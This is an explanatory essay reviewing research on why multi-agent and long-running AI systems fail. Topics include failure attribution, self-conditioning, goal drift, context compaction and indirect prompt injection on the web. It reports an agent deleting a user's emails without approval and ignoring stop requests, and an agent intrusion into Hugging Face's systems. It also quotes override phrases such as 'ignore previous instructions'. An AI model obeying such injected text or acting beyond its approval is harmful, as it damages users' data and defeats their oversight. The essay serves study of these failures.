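The card reader case could belong to all three groups, because the café owner never said which sources of firmware were acceptable, the planner dropped the word "reportedly", and nobody checked the firmware. The claim is most useful for the first group, because people often write the specifications. It is much less useful for handoffs and checks, where any relevant text comes from the agents.

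But the group names can be misleading. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and put the share of misalignment between agents at 32.3%. Withholding information accounted for only 0.8% and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Drifting off the task (7.4%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) were more common, and a single agent can do both.

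*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a passage in which Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove all these failures. They compared agent teams to organisations, which can fail badly despite capable members if the structure is flawed. Anthropic's results only partly fit this argument. Newer models were much better at settling conflicts and spotting liars, but even groups of Mythos 5 agents did worse than one agent with all the facts.

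### Which agent, and which step

After a failure, an engineer wants to know which message caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test for language models. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If τ is the record of a failed run, the set of decisive errors is

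C(τ) = {(i, t) : correcting agent i's mistake at step t makes the run succeed}

When the set has several members, the earliest counts as the answer. In the card reader case, the run might have succeeded if the researcher had kept the forum author's doubts, the planner had asked for a source, or the technician had checked the firmware. If all three omissions count as mistakes, the answer is the researcher, who came first. This convention is workable for debugging, but it doesn't make the researcher more to blame than the planner.

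The definition also limits the answer, i, to agents in the team, which excludes the author of a web page, the user and the company that trained the model. A method with a perfect score on Who&When would locate the faulty handoff but would not answer the four questions about authors, access, permissions and training.

Even people found it hard to identify which agent and step caused a failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. On records from one carefully hand-built team of agents, step accuracy was at most 8.8%.

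Later methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using Anthropic's Opus 5, identified the agent in 71.2% of failures and the step in 55.2% for software-generated teams, compared with 63.8% and 29.3% for the hand-built team. With the same model, a simple method that reads the record one step at a time found the exact step in 42.4% of failures of the software-generated teams, so much of the progress may come from stronger models. In *DeFA* (2026), a step-by-step method found the exact step in only 27.2% of failures but came within three steps in 60.9%, which would save an engineer a lot of reading.

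*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well on the benchmark by exploiting where the labelled errors tend to fall, so it compares its scores with those from guessing by position. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on annotators to judge what caused a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so the cause is known. *DeFA* notes that some of these failures still have more than one acceptable answer, presumably because a later agent could also have prevented the failure.

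*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro out of its tests because accuracy at finding the error in them is already close to its ceiling. Finding the error is still difficult when agents work in teams. *MAESTRO* (2026) observes that faulty runs often finish without any error message, and that language models asked to judge the cause can disagree even when they see the same evidence.

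### A thousand agents

Large teams can still do impressive work. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents shared a codebase and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws together. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens and was free to search more widely. In the code that the separate agents searched, the two approaches cost about the same per flaw.

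The largest experiment is reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). One lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens had taken 11 days, with a purpose-built platform and a researcher giving direction. The new team started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, some definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. The lead then assigned the work, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

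The team used a third as many tokens as the earlier run, which used about six billion, so it wrote roughly two billion. People wrote a tiny fraction of what the helpers read. The claim also describes this outcome well, because the people asked for a proof of the theorem and got one.

The set-up removed most of the dangers in the other experiments. Every agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, so no stranger could write to it. A classifier checked each shell command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The proof checker Lean also checked the proofs, so the source of an idea hardly mattered. If one helper left a false claim in the database and fifty others believed it, they would waste time, but Lean would reject any proof that relied on it. The café's technician has no such checker for the sentence about the firmware, so it matters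 a great deal that it came from a forum.

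## Long runs in which an agent reads its own earlier output

An agent on a long task reads more and more of its own earlier output. A guess it wrote at step 5 is still in its context at step 50, even if the guess was wrong.

The agent's own text is usually not the largest part of the context. In the simulated bug fix with Claude Code, the model wrote about 15% of the tokens. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in real runs of models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool output took up the largest share and kept growing. But the agent's text includes its plan, its conclusions and the tool calls that determined what it read. And when the harness compacts a full context, a summary written by the model can replace almost everything else.

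In the notation used earlier, this text is o. It comes partly from the operator's and user's text, since the agent would have written nothing without a task. A defender of the claim could therefore say that they indirectly wrote o. But o also depends on what the agent read, on its training and on chance. Two runs that start from the same prompt can produce different notes, which can then lead to different actions.

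### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

The simplest model of a long run treats each step as an independent chance to fail. If each of N steps succeeds with probability p, the chance of a run without mistakes is

p^N

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9% moves that point to 693 steps, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs.

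Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without step-by-step reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

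The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still did worse when the history contained errors.

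Self-conditioning begins only after an agent's first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a run with no mistakes, but it makes further mistakes more likely. In a hypothetical 100-step run with the first mistake at step 20, an agent that stayed 99% accurate would make about one more mistake, while one whose accuracy dropped to 90% would make about eight more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues that success over long runs depends mainly on how often agents detect their errors and recover. It cites an older coding agent, built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may be because edits fail more often in harder files.

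Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Later work suggests that reasoning protects a model less when it has to look at the faulty text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% with one wrong solution and fell to 95% with two. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

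Most of these wrong solutions came from other models, so they test how errors in general influence a model. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy fell from round to round, but taking a majority vote among fresh attempts improved accuracy.

### A record that says the work is done

Deleting errors from an agent's history can backfire when the agent has already changed something outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through planning tasks, just after the agents had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue for an event. They edited the history, left the saved plan alone and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished items the new model got right.

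A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share from 51% to 66%, compared with a note of the same length that contained no guidance. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had already saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The correct value was in the context both times, but the rewritten history suggested that nothing was left to fix.

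The user's request was the same throughout, so these differences came entirely from the record of the run. False records also arise without any editing. Of 1,074 runs that the original agents declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the tool's reply had confirmed as saved. The reply showed only that the value had been saved, but later steps could easily treat it as proof that the value was right.

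### Moving away from the assigned goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently but end up pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt assigned a goal, such as making a profit, while emails and news articles pushed the agent towards a competing one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

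When the prompt said only that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Making the prompt clearer by adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift, which supports the claim.

A clear prompt helped less in another version of the experiment, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence that agents continue the pattern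 of their own past behaviour.

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across their tests.

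One of their experiments comes close to testing the claim directly. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt so that the goal was to cut emissions. If the prompt determined the behaviour, the agent should have switched. GPT and Gemini models did, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, as did Qwen3-235B, even though the operator's prompt now specified it. The agents' own history was not the only influence, because by then they were also receiving messages in the simulation that pushed for profit. The researchers also didn't announce the change, and a person might miss a silent edit to instructions they had read weeks ago.

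### What a summary leaves out

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can read at once. Compaction keeps a long run within this limit by summarizing earlier text, but whatever the summary omits "no longer reaches the LLM" (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported losing emails to an OpenClaw agent. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down.

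Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. The explanation also comes from Yue herself. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wonders whether she missed one. OpenClaw reloads some of these files on every turn, so a leftover instruction could have survived the compaction that removed her request to wait.

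Compaction also can't fully explain why the agent ignored the messages to stop, because those messages were new. Perhaps the harness held them back until the current run ended. The agent had meanwhile written itself the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" in the commands that Willison describes.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait remained in only 25 of the summaries. By my calculation, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

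Here the context was missing a safeguard that the user had written, whereas in most of the earlier experiments it contained harmful text that was not in the user's messages. Someone who read everything the user wrote would correctly conclude that the agent had been told to wait, but the model no longer had that instruction in its context when it acted.

More recent models lose fewer instructions, though not all of them do well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The harness had explicitly prompted the models to include constraints that should persist. Losses also grew from 0.92 rules in the first summary to 1.93 by the tenth, because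 each summary drew on the one before.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost about 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. Losing a rule doesn't always lead an agent to break it. Forgetting also can't have started the cheating on the programming task, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction.

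A user's constraints can survive repeated summarizing without a better prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to copy the constraints into a separate list, which the harness added to each summary. More than 90% of them then survived, compared with 1% to 12% on average in the same tests without the list.

### Loops that nobody told to stop

AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, popularized running a model in a loop. The user supplied a goal, and the program repeatedly called GPT-4 to choose a step, carry it out and review the result. Early users often found it repeating the same steps without finishing.

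A loop like this becomes more expensive as it runs because every call resends the growing record, as *CoACT* (2026) explains for coding agents. In *Day 12*, the developer 高見龍 (2026) demonstrated this with a home-made coding agent and a fake model that always asked to list the same files. In eight seconds the agent made 164 requests, which grew from 3.9 to 48.4 kilobytes. If the growth was steady, the agent sent about 4.3 megabytes in total for a record of less than 50 kilobytes. The developer fixed this by limiting the agent to 20 turns.

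Real loops have cost far more. Nwaneri (2026), in *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop*, describes a Claude Code loop from July 2025 that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent found a corrupted ledger entry, and the tool it used to process the entry failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

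Both writers say that the agents did exactly what they were told or built to do, which is a fair description of an agent that keeps trying to finish its task. But nobody had asked for 15,000 attempts, and reading the prompt would not have revealed the missing limit, which belongs in the harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) identified faults of this kind in 47 agent projects. In one, the program keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one in the right format, with no limit on retries. If the model kept making the same formatting error, the program would run indefinitely.

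Better models should make fewer of the errors that trigger such loops, but they can't add a limit if the software has none. Some agents have the opposite problem. Salle and colleagues note that agents replicating research papers tend to stop early. To restart them, the harness answers any message without a tool call with a stock message that came with the software, telling the agent to take the next step and that it has plenty of time left.

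For runaway costs, it makes sense to look first at whoever built or configured the loop, because they could have limited the turns, time or spending without predicting what the agent would write. Those limits would do much less to protect Yue's inbox, because an agent can delete hundreds of emails in a few turns. The useful safeguard there would have been a mail tool that required the user's approval before deleting anything, regardless of what was in the summary.

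## Measurements of who writes for agents and who runs them

The experiments with planted text did not establish how often agents encounter such text in ordinary use, and the risk from hostile pages depends heavily on that frequency.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made one of the first large counts of instructions to AI systems on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

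They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier work, swapped in synonyms to make more, and searched for all 3,963. Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches and kept those where the text worked as an instruction to a machine rather than an example of one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display, because a phrase there is very unlikely to be anything but an instruction. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl.

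Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 confirmed injections. The researchers searched those engines for the phrases directly, so only the Common Crawl data indicates how common injections are. In that data, 9,676 pages contained at least one injection, or about one page in 124,000.

Agents don't read at random, and someone who wants to reach them will put the text where they are likely to read it. The search also missed some kinds of injection, so the true rate is higher.

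### Who wrote the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl injections by who had put them on the page.

| Who added the text | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job adverts | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

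These shares depend heavily on whether injections or hosts are counted. Comments make up 1.8% of the injections but appear on 28% of the affected hosts. More than half of the site operators' injections were in HTTP headers, where a single setting can attach the same sentence to every page on a site, while a commenter usually has to write each comment.

Somebody other than the site's operator wrote the text in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, a provenance label that recorded only the website's address would suggest the wrong author.

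The reviewers also inferred what each injection was for, and could give it more than one purpose. This table covers all 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
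| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these authors were protecting their own pages. Some forbade AI systems to train on the content or reuse a biography. Others tried to catch bots with a test such as "If you are an AI, include X in your response", often in a sign-up form or a forum.

There may be more protective authors than the table shows. The most common template is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive, but they also find that the usual targets are scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. A site owner who fills a scraper's database with random numbers may well see this as self-defence. The same command could also spoil the results for someone who only wanted a summary of the page.

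About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page in a browser, so a user checking what the agent was about to read would usually see nothing wrong. Some were in headers or comments in the page's code, and others were in tiny or pale type. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

### How often the instructions worked

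Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 pages, each containing a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. A person checked every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
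| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Everything the server sent, headers included | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8.0% of injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The rates for HTML and full server responses were low partly because many of those pages were too long for the model's context window. But the snapshots caused few failures and had the same rate as HTML, so page structure also seems to lower the rate. The model may be able to tell from the structure that the injected text was hidden, or that it was in a part of the page irrelevant to the summary.

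The makers of the harness choose the format. Plain text makes a hidden sentence more persuasive by removing the signs that it was hidden. But it also drops the HTTP headers, so the injections they held, about half of all those in the study, would never reach the model.

These rates are far below some of those in the laboratory, where attackers could rewrite their text until it worked. Most injections on the web are fixed strings that their authors may never have tried on a model. The trials also tested only summaries, so a model that followed an injection might return random numbers, but it had no tools to do anything worse. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

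### What a search for phrases misses

A search for a list of known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently, written in a language the list doesn't cover, or placed inside an image. Common Crawl also lacks most pages that require a login, and a site could show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their figure as a lower bound.

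The choice of phrases also affects what the injections appear to have in common. The researchers report that 99% try to override the model's task directly, but they found the injections by searching for phrases that do this. A search for those 3,963 phrases might miss the seller's text that steered recommendations in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although that text would be much better at changing what an agent does than a request for random numbers.

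Google describes a similar search of Common Crawl in *AI threats in the wild*, a post from April 2026. It first matched phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and finally had people review the results. Most of the early matches were educational material about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One page tried to lure agents to another page that never finished loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and most seemed to come from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks.

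Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Its post doesn't give the count for either month, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The post also leaves out social media, which Google has left for a separate study.

Neither search found much sophisticated crime, but the number of criminals matters less to the claim than the number of people writing for agents. Thousands of web pages already address AI systems directly, and the people who send agents to those pages generally had no part in writing them.

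### Timing the posts on a social network for agents

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Some observers took this as a sign that the agents were acting on their own, while others suspected that people were telling them what to post. The sceptics were in effect applying the claim to a whole population of agents.

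Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how far the sceptics were right. Agents on Moltbook normally visited the site on a heartbeat, which at first meant every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while a person would prompt it at odd times. For every account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

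CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Over fourteen days, 15.3% of the 9,838 classifiable accounts were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while 29.9% were in between. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too few times to classify.

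Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. None came from a clearly regular account. Li attributed four themes to people and one to the platform's own suggestions, and left one undecided. The method treats the earliest post containing certain keywords as the origin of a theme, so it could pick an unrelated post when a keyword is broad, such as "existence" for the consciousness theme.

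### How a shutdown can make a regular agent look human

On 31 January, a security breach forced Moltbook offline for what Li gives as 44 hours. Suppose an agent posts every four hours without fail, and the shutdown falls in the middle of its record. Its intervals are 4, 4, 44, 4 and 4 hours. The mean is 12 hours and the standard deviation is 16, so the agent scores

16 ÷ 12 = 1.33

This puts it in the human-influenced group, although nobody prompted it at odd times. A longer record reduces the effect of the gap, but an agent that kept to the same timetable for all fourteen days, apart from the shutdown, would still score about 1.02 and stay in that group.

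Li's account of the method says that it excludes intervals of less than a second. It doesn't mention excluding the shutdown. (The length of the shutdown is itself uncertain. The closing and reopening times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, but Li also counts comments on a day when the site was supposedly offline, so the reopening date may be a day late.)

The gap affects only accounts that posted both before and after it, and many accounts joined later, so it is unclear how much of the 54.8% it explains. Li also calculated scores over shorter windows. Just after the restart, 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous, and a few days later 39.3% did, compared with 15.3% overall. Li explains that longer windows reveal irregularity that shorter ones hide. The shutdown would produce the same pattern, but it can't explain everything, since only 9.2% of accounts looked autonomous in the busy days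 around the breach.

Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the restart. The site had cancelled every agent's credentials, so people had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-influenced agents came back first. But if an account had posted before the breach and returned quickly, its posting history includes the gap left by the shutdown, which raises its irregularity score whether or not a human influenced it. Li also says elsewhere in the paper that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators re-engaged, which seems to conflict with that conclusion.

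The timing scores had no significant association with promotional language in the posts or with the kind of account that owned the agent. Li treats these as separate signals of human involvement. They may be, but neither confirms the timing method. Li acknowledges that there was no set of posts whose true origin was known.

### Other reasons for irregular timing

The platform's timetable changed during the study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook's instructions went from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check, for five days under each timetable, would score about 1.24 and look human-influenced, even though it had followed its schedule exactly.

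Lewis (2026) replies to Li in *Autoreflection* that regular timing is strong evidence of automation, but irregular timing is not proof of a human. An agent's timing may be irregular because it responds when somebody mentions it, hits a rate limit, runs out of tokens or stops when its owner closes the laptop.

The busiest accounts support this objection. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their 40-day study and found that 99 had irregular timing. Yet their median intervals were below four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. These results show that a machine's timing can be very irregular, though the scores aren't directly comparable with Li's because these intervals include comments and Li's don't.

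Lewis used the same kind of evidence to find posts that people probably hadn't typed. An agent called Dominus had asked on Moltbook whether it was experiencing anything or just executing instructions. That post's timing doesn't show who wrote it, but on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody typing the comments one by one could have posted that fast, though an owner could still have told the agent earlier in the day to discuss consciousness.

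### Why scheduled does not mean unprompted

Even a perfect timing test would show only whether somebody intervened before each post. An agent that runs on a schedule can still receive instructions that a person wrote weeks earlier.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook and scheduled a session roughly every 20 minutes. Each session began with a short directive. The agent then read a file listing seven steps to perform in order, starting with checking its notifications and replying to comments on its posts. Each agent went through about 400 sessions in a week. If the agents posted regularly, Li's method would class them as autonomous, although people had written both the directive and the checklist. The researchers also restarted some sessions by hand when the server or the platform's limits interrupted them,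 which would make the timing less regular without changing who wrote the instructions.

On an ordinary Moltbook agent, much of the checklist came from the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the process, which began when an operator installed Moltbook's skill, a file of instructions for using the site. As instructed, the agent added an entry to its own heartbeat file, and from then on it regularly fetched a second file from Moltbook's server and followed it. The operator might have read that second file on the day of installation, but Moltbook could change it at any time. Moltbook had the same kind of access as the outsider who kept editing Ash's constitution, but one edit by Moltbook could reach thousands of agents.

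Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared behaviour before and after each. After Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main forum, such posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. That figure overstates how much the agents obeyed, because the total number of posts fell too, and cryptocurrency's share of the forum dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. After Moltbook completely redesigned the heartbeat file around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. General encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.

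These comparisons have no control group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons. A limit on new agents cut their first-day activity by 88%, but the platform could presumably have enforced that limit regardless of what the agents read. Still, the results fit the simple explanation that agents tended to do what was on the checklist Moltbook wrote.

Before the breach, 17.2% of posts used "my human" or a similar phrase, which Li attributes to Moltbook's suggestion that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Lewis points to another influence, OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md template, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Reading this before every visit gives an agent some encouragement to post about its identity, even if its owner never raised the subject.

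Lewis argues that the earliest posts about life on Moltbook must have drawn on the agents' context, because the models finished training before the site existed. This supports the claim in its wide sense but does very little to settle it in the narrow sense, because the context could include the owner's wishes, the platform's checklist, the template and other agents' earlier posts.

### How many people run the agents

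Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the time of the breach. Li reports that the security company Wiz examined the exposed database and found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or about 88 agents per account. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, used public profiles and found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents as their owners. All but eight controlled exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms (large groups of accounts under common control).

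Part of the difference may come from what each group counted, since a registered agent doesn't need a public profile or a linked owner. Counting X accounts may also overstate the number of people who own agents. Somebody who wanted to run 50 agents could have created 50 accounts with no profile picture or description, and 71.1% of the owners' accounts had neither.

In the first part of Li's study, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected, posting nearly all of them on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Such timing can suggest that accounts are run together, but it doesn't identify who runs them. Li concludes that a single person controlled all four. However, their comments were more varied in content than those of ordinary accounts, so Li also allows for several operators working together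 or one who used many different prompts.

### Tracing an agent to its operator's account

Someone who receives harassing messages from an agent can't see who runs it. The company that provides the model can see which account pays for each call, but not what the agent does with the result. In 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the two companies separately noticed something wrong and identified the source only when they connected their investigations.

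Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect an agent's activity to the account running it. Suppose an agent keeps sending a shop false refund claims. The shop reports this to an authority with permission to make tracing requests, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority arranges for the shop's next reply to include an invented case number, RMA-7T4Q19. When the agent reads the reply, its harness adds the text to the context and sends it to the model provider. The authority then asks each likely provider to search its logs for that number within a few minutes of the reply. If a provider finds the number, it can look up the account.

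The method uses the same opening as indirect prompt injection, but the agent doesn't have to obey the text or even mention it.

An exact code is very reliable if it reaches the model, and the researchers recovered every one that did when the operator wasn't trying to interfere. Ordinary processing can still lose it. A phone agent may mishear the number, and a web agent may summarise the page without it. The authority can therefore mark the interaction with general properties instead, such as an angry tone, a particular topic or an unusual page layout. None of these is distinctive alone, so it secretly chooses a set K of several properties and works them all into the text. The provider runs a classifier over each session, and if D is the set of properties it detects, the session matches when

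|D ∩ K| ≥ m

where m is the number of chosen properties that must be present. A higher m produces fewer false matches but misses more of the right sessions.

| Type of session | Properties chosen | Matches needed (m) | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
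| Conversations, stricter rule | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages, stricter rule | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |

Even small error rates produce many false matches when a provider has many users. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search window, the first rule would match about 150 of them by mistake. The stricter rule would match about 20, but it would miss the right conversation about a fifth of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for investigators to review. Marking a second interaction with the same agent could narrow the list if the agent uses the same account again.

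The tests were also fairly easy for the method. A language model wrote all the conversations, and real ones may be harder to classify. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the properties. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

The protocol works only if the provider cooperates and keeps logs that link each call to an account. The authority also needs a way to get the agent to read the marked text, and needs to know when it did. Getting the text read is easy if the agent answers messages, but if it only visits websites of its own choosing, someone has to guess where it will go next. An operator who expects to be traced can rewrite or discard incoming text, though this usually makes the agent work less well. If an operator runs an open model on private hardware, there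 is no provider log to search, so Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents.

Letting outsiders ask a provider which of its customers read a certain sentence is risky. The search would run inside the provider, so the authority wouldn't see other people's conversations. Chocron and colleagues also want only authorised bodies to make requests, with a record of each request and a review before anybody acts on a match. These safeguards matter because a false match could get an innocent customer's account suspended, or worse.

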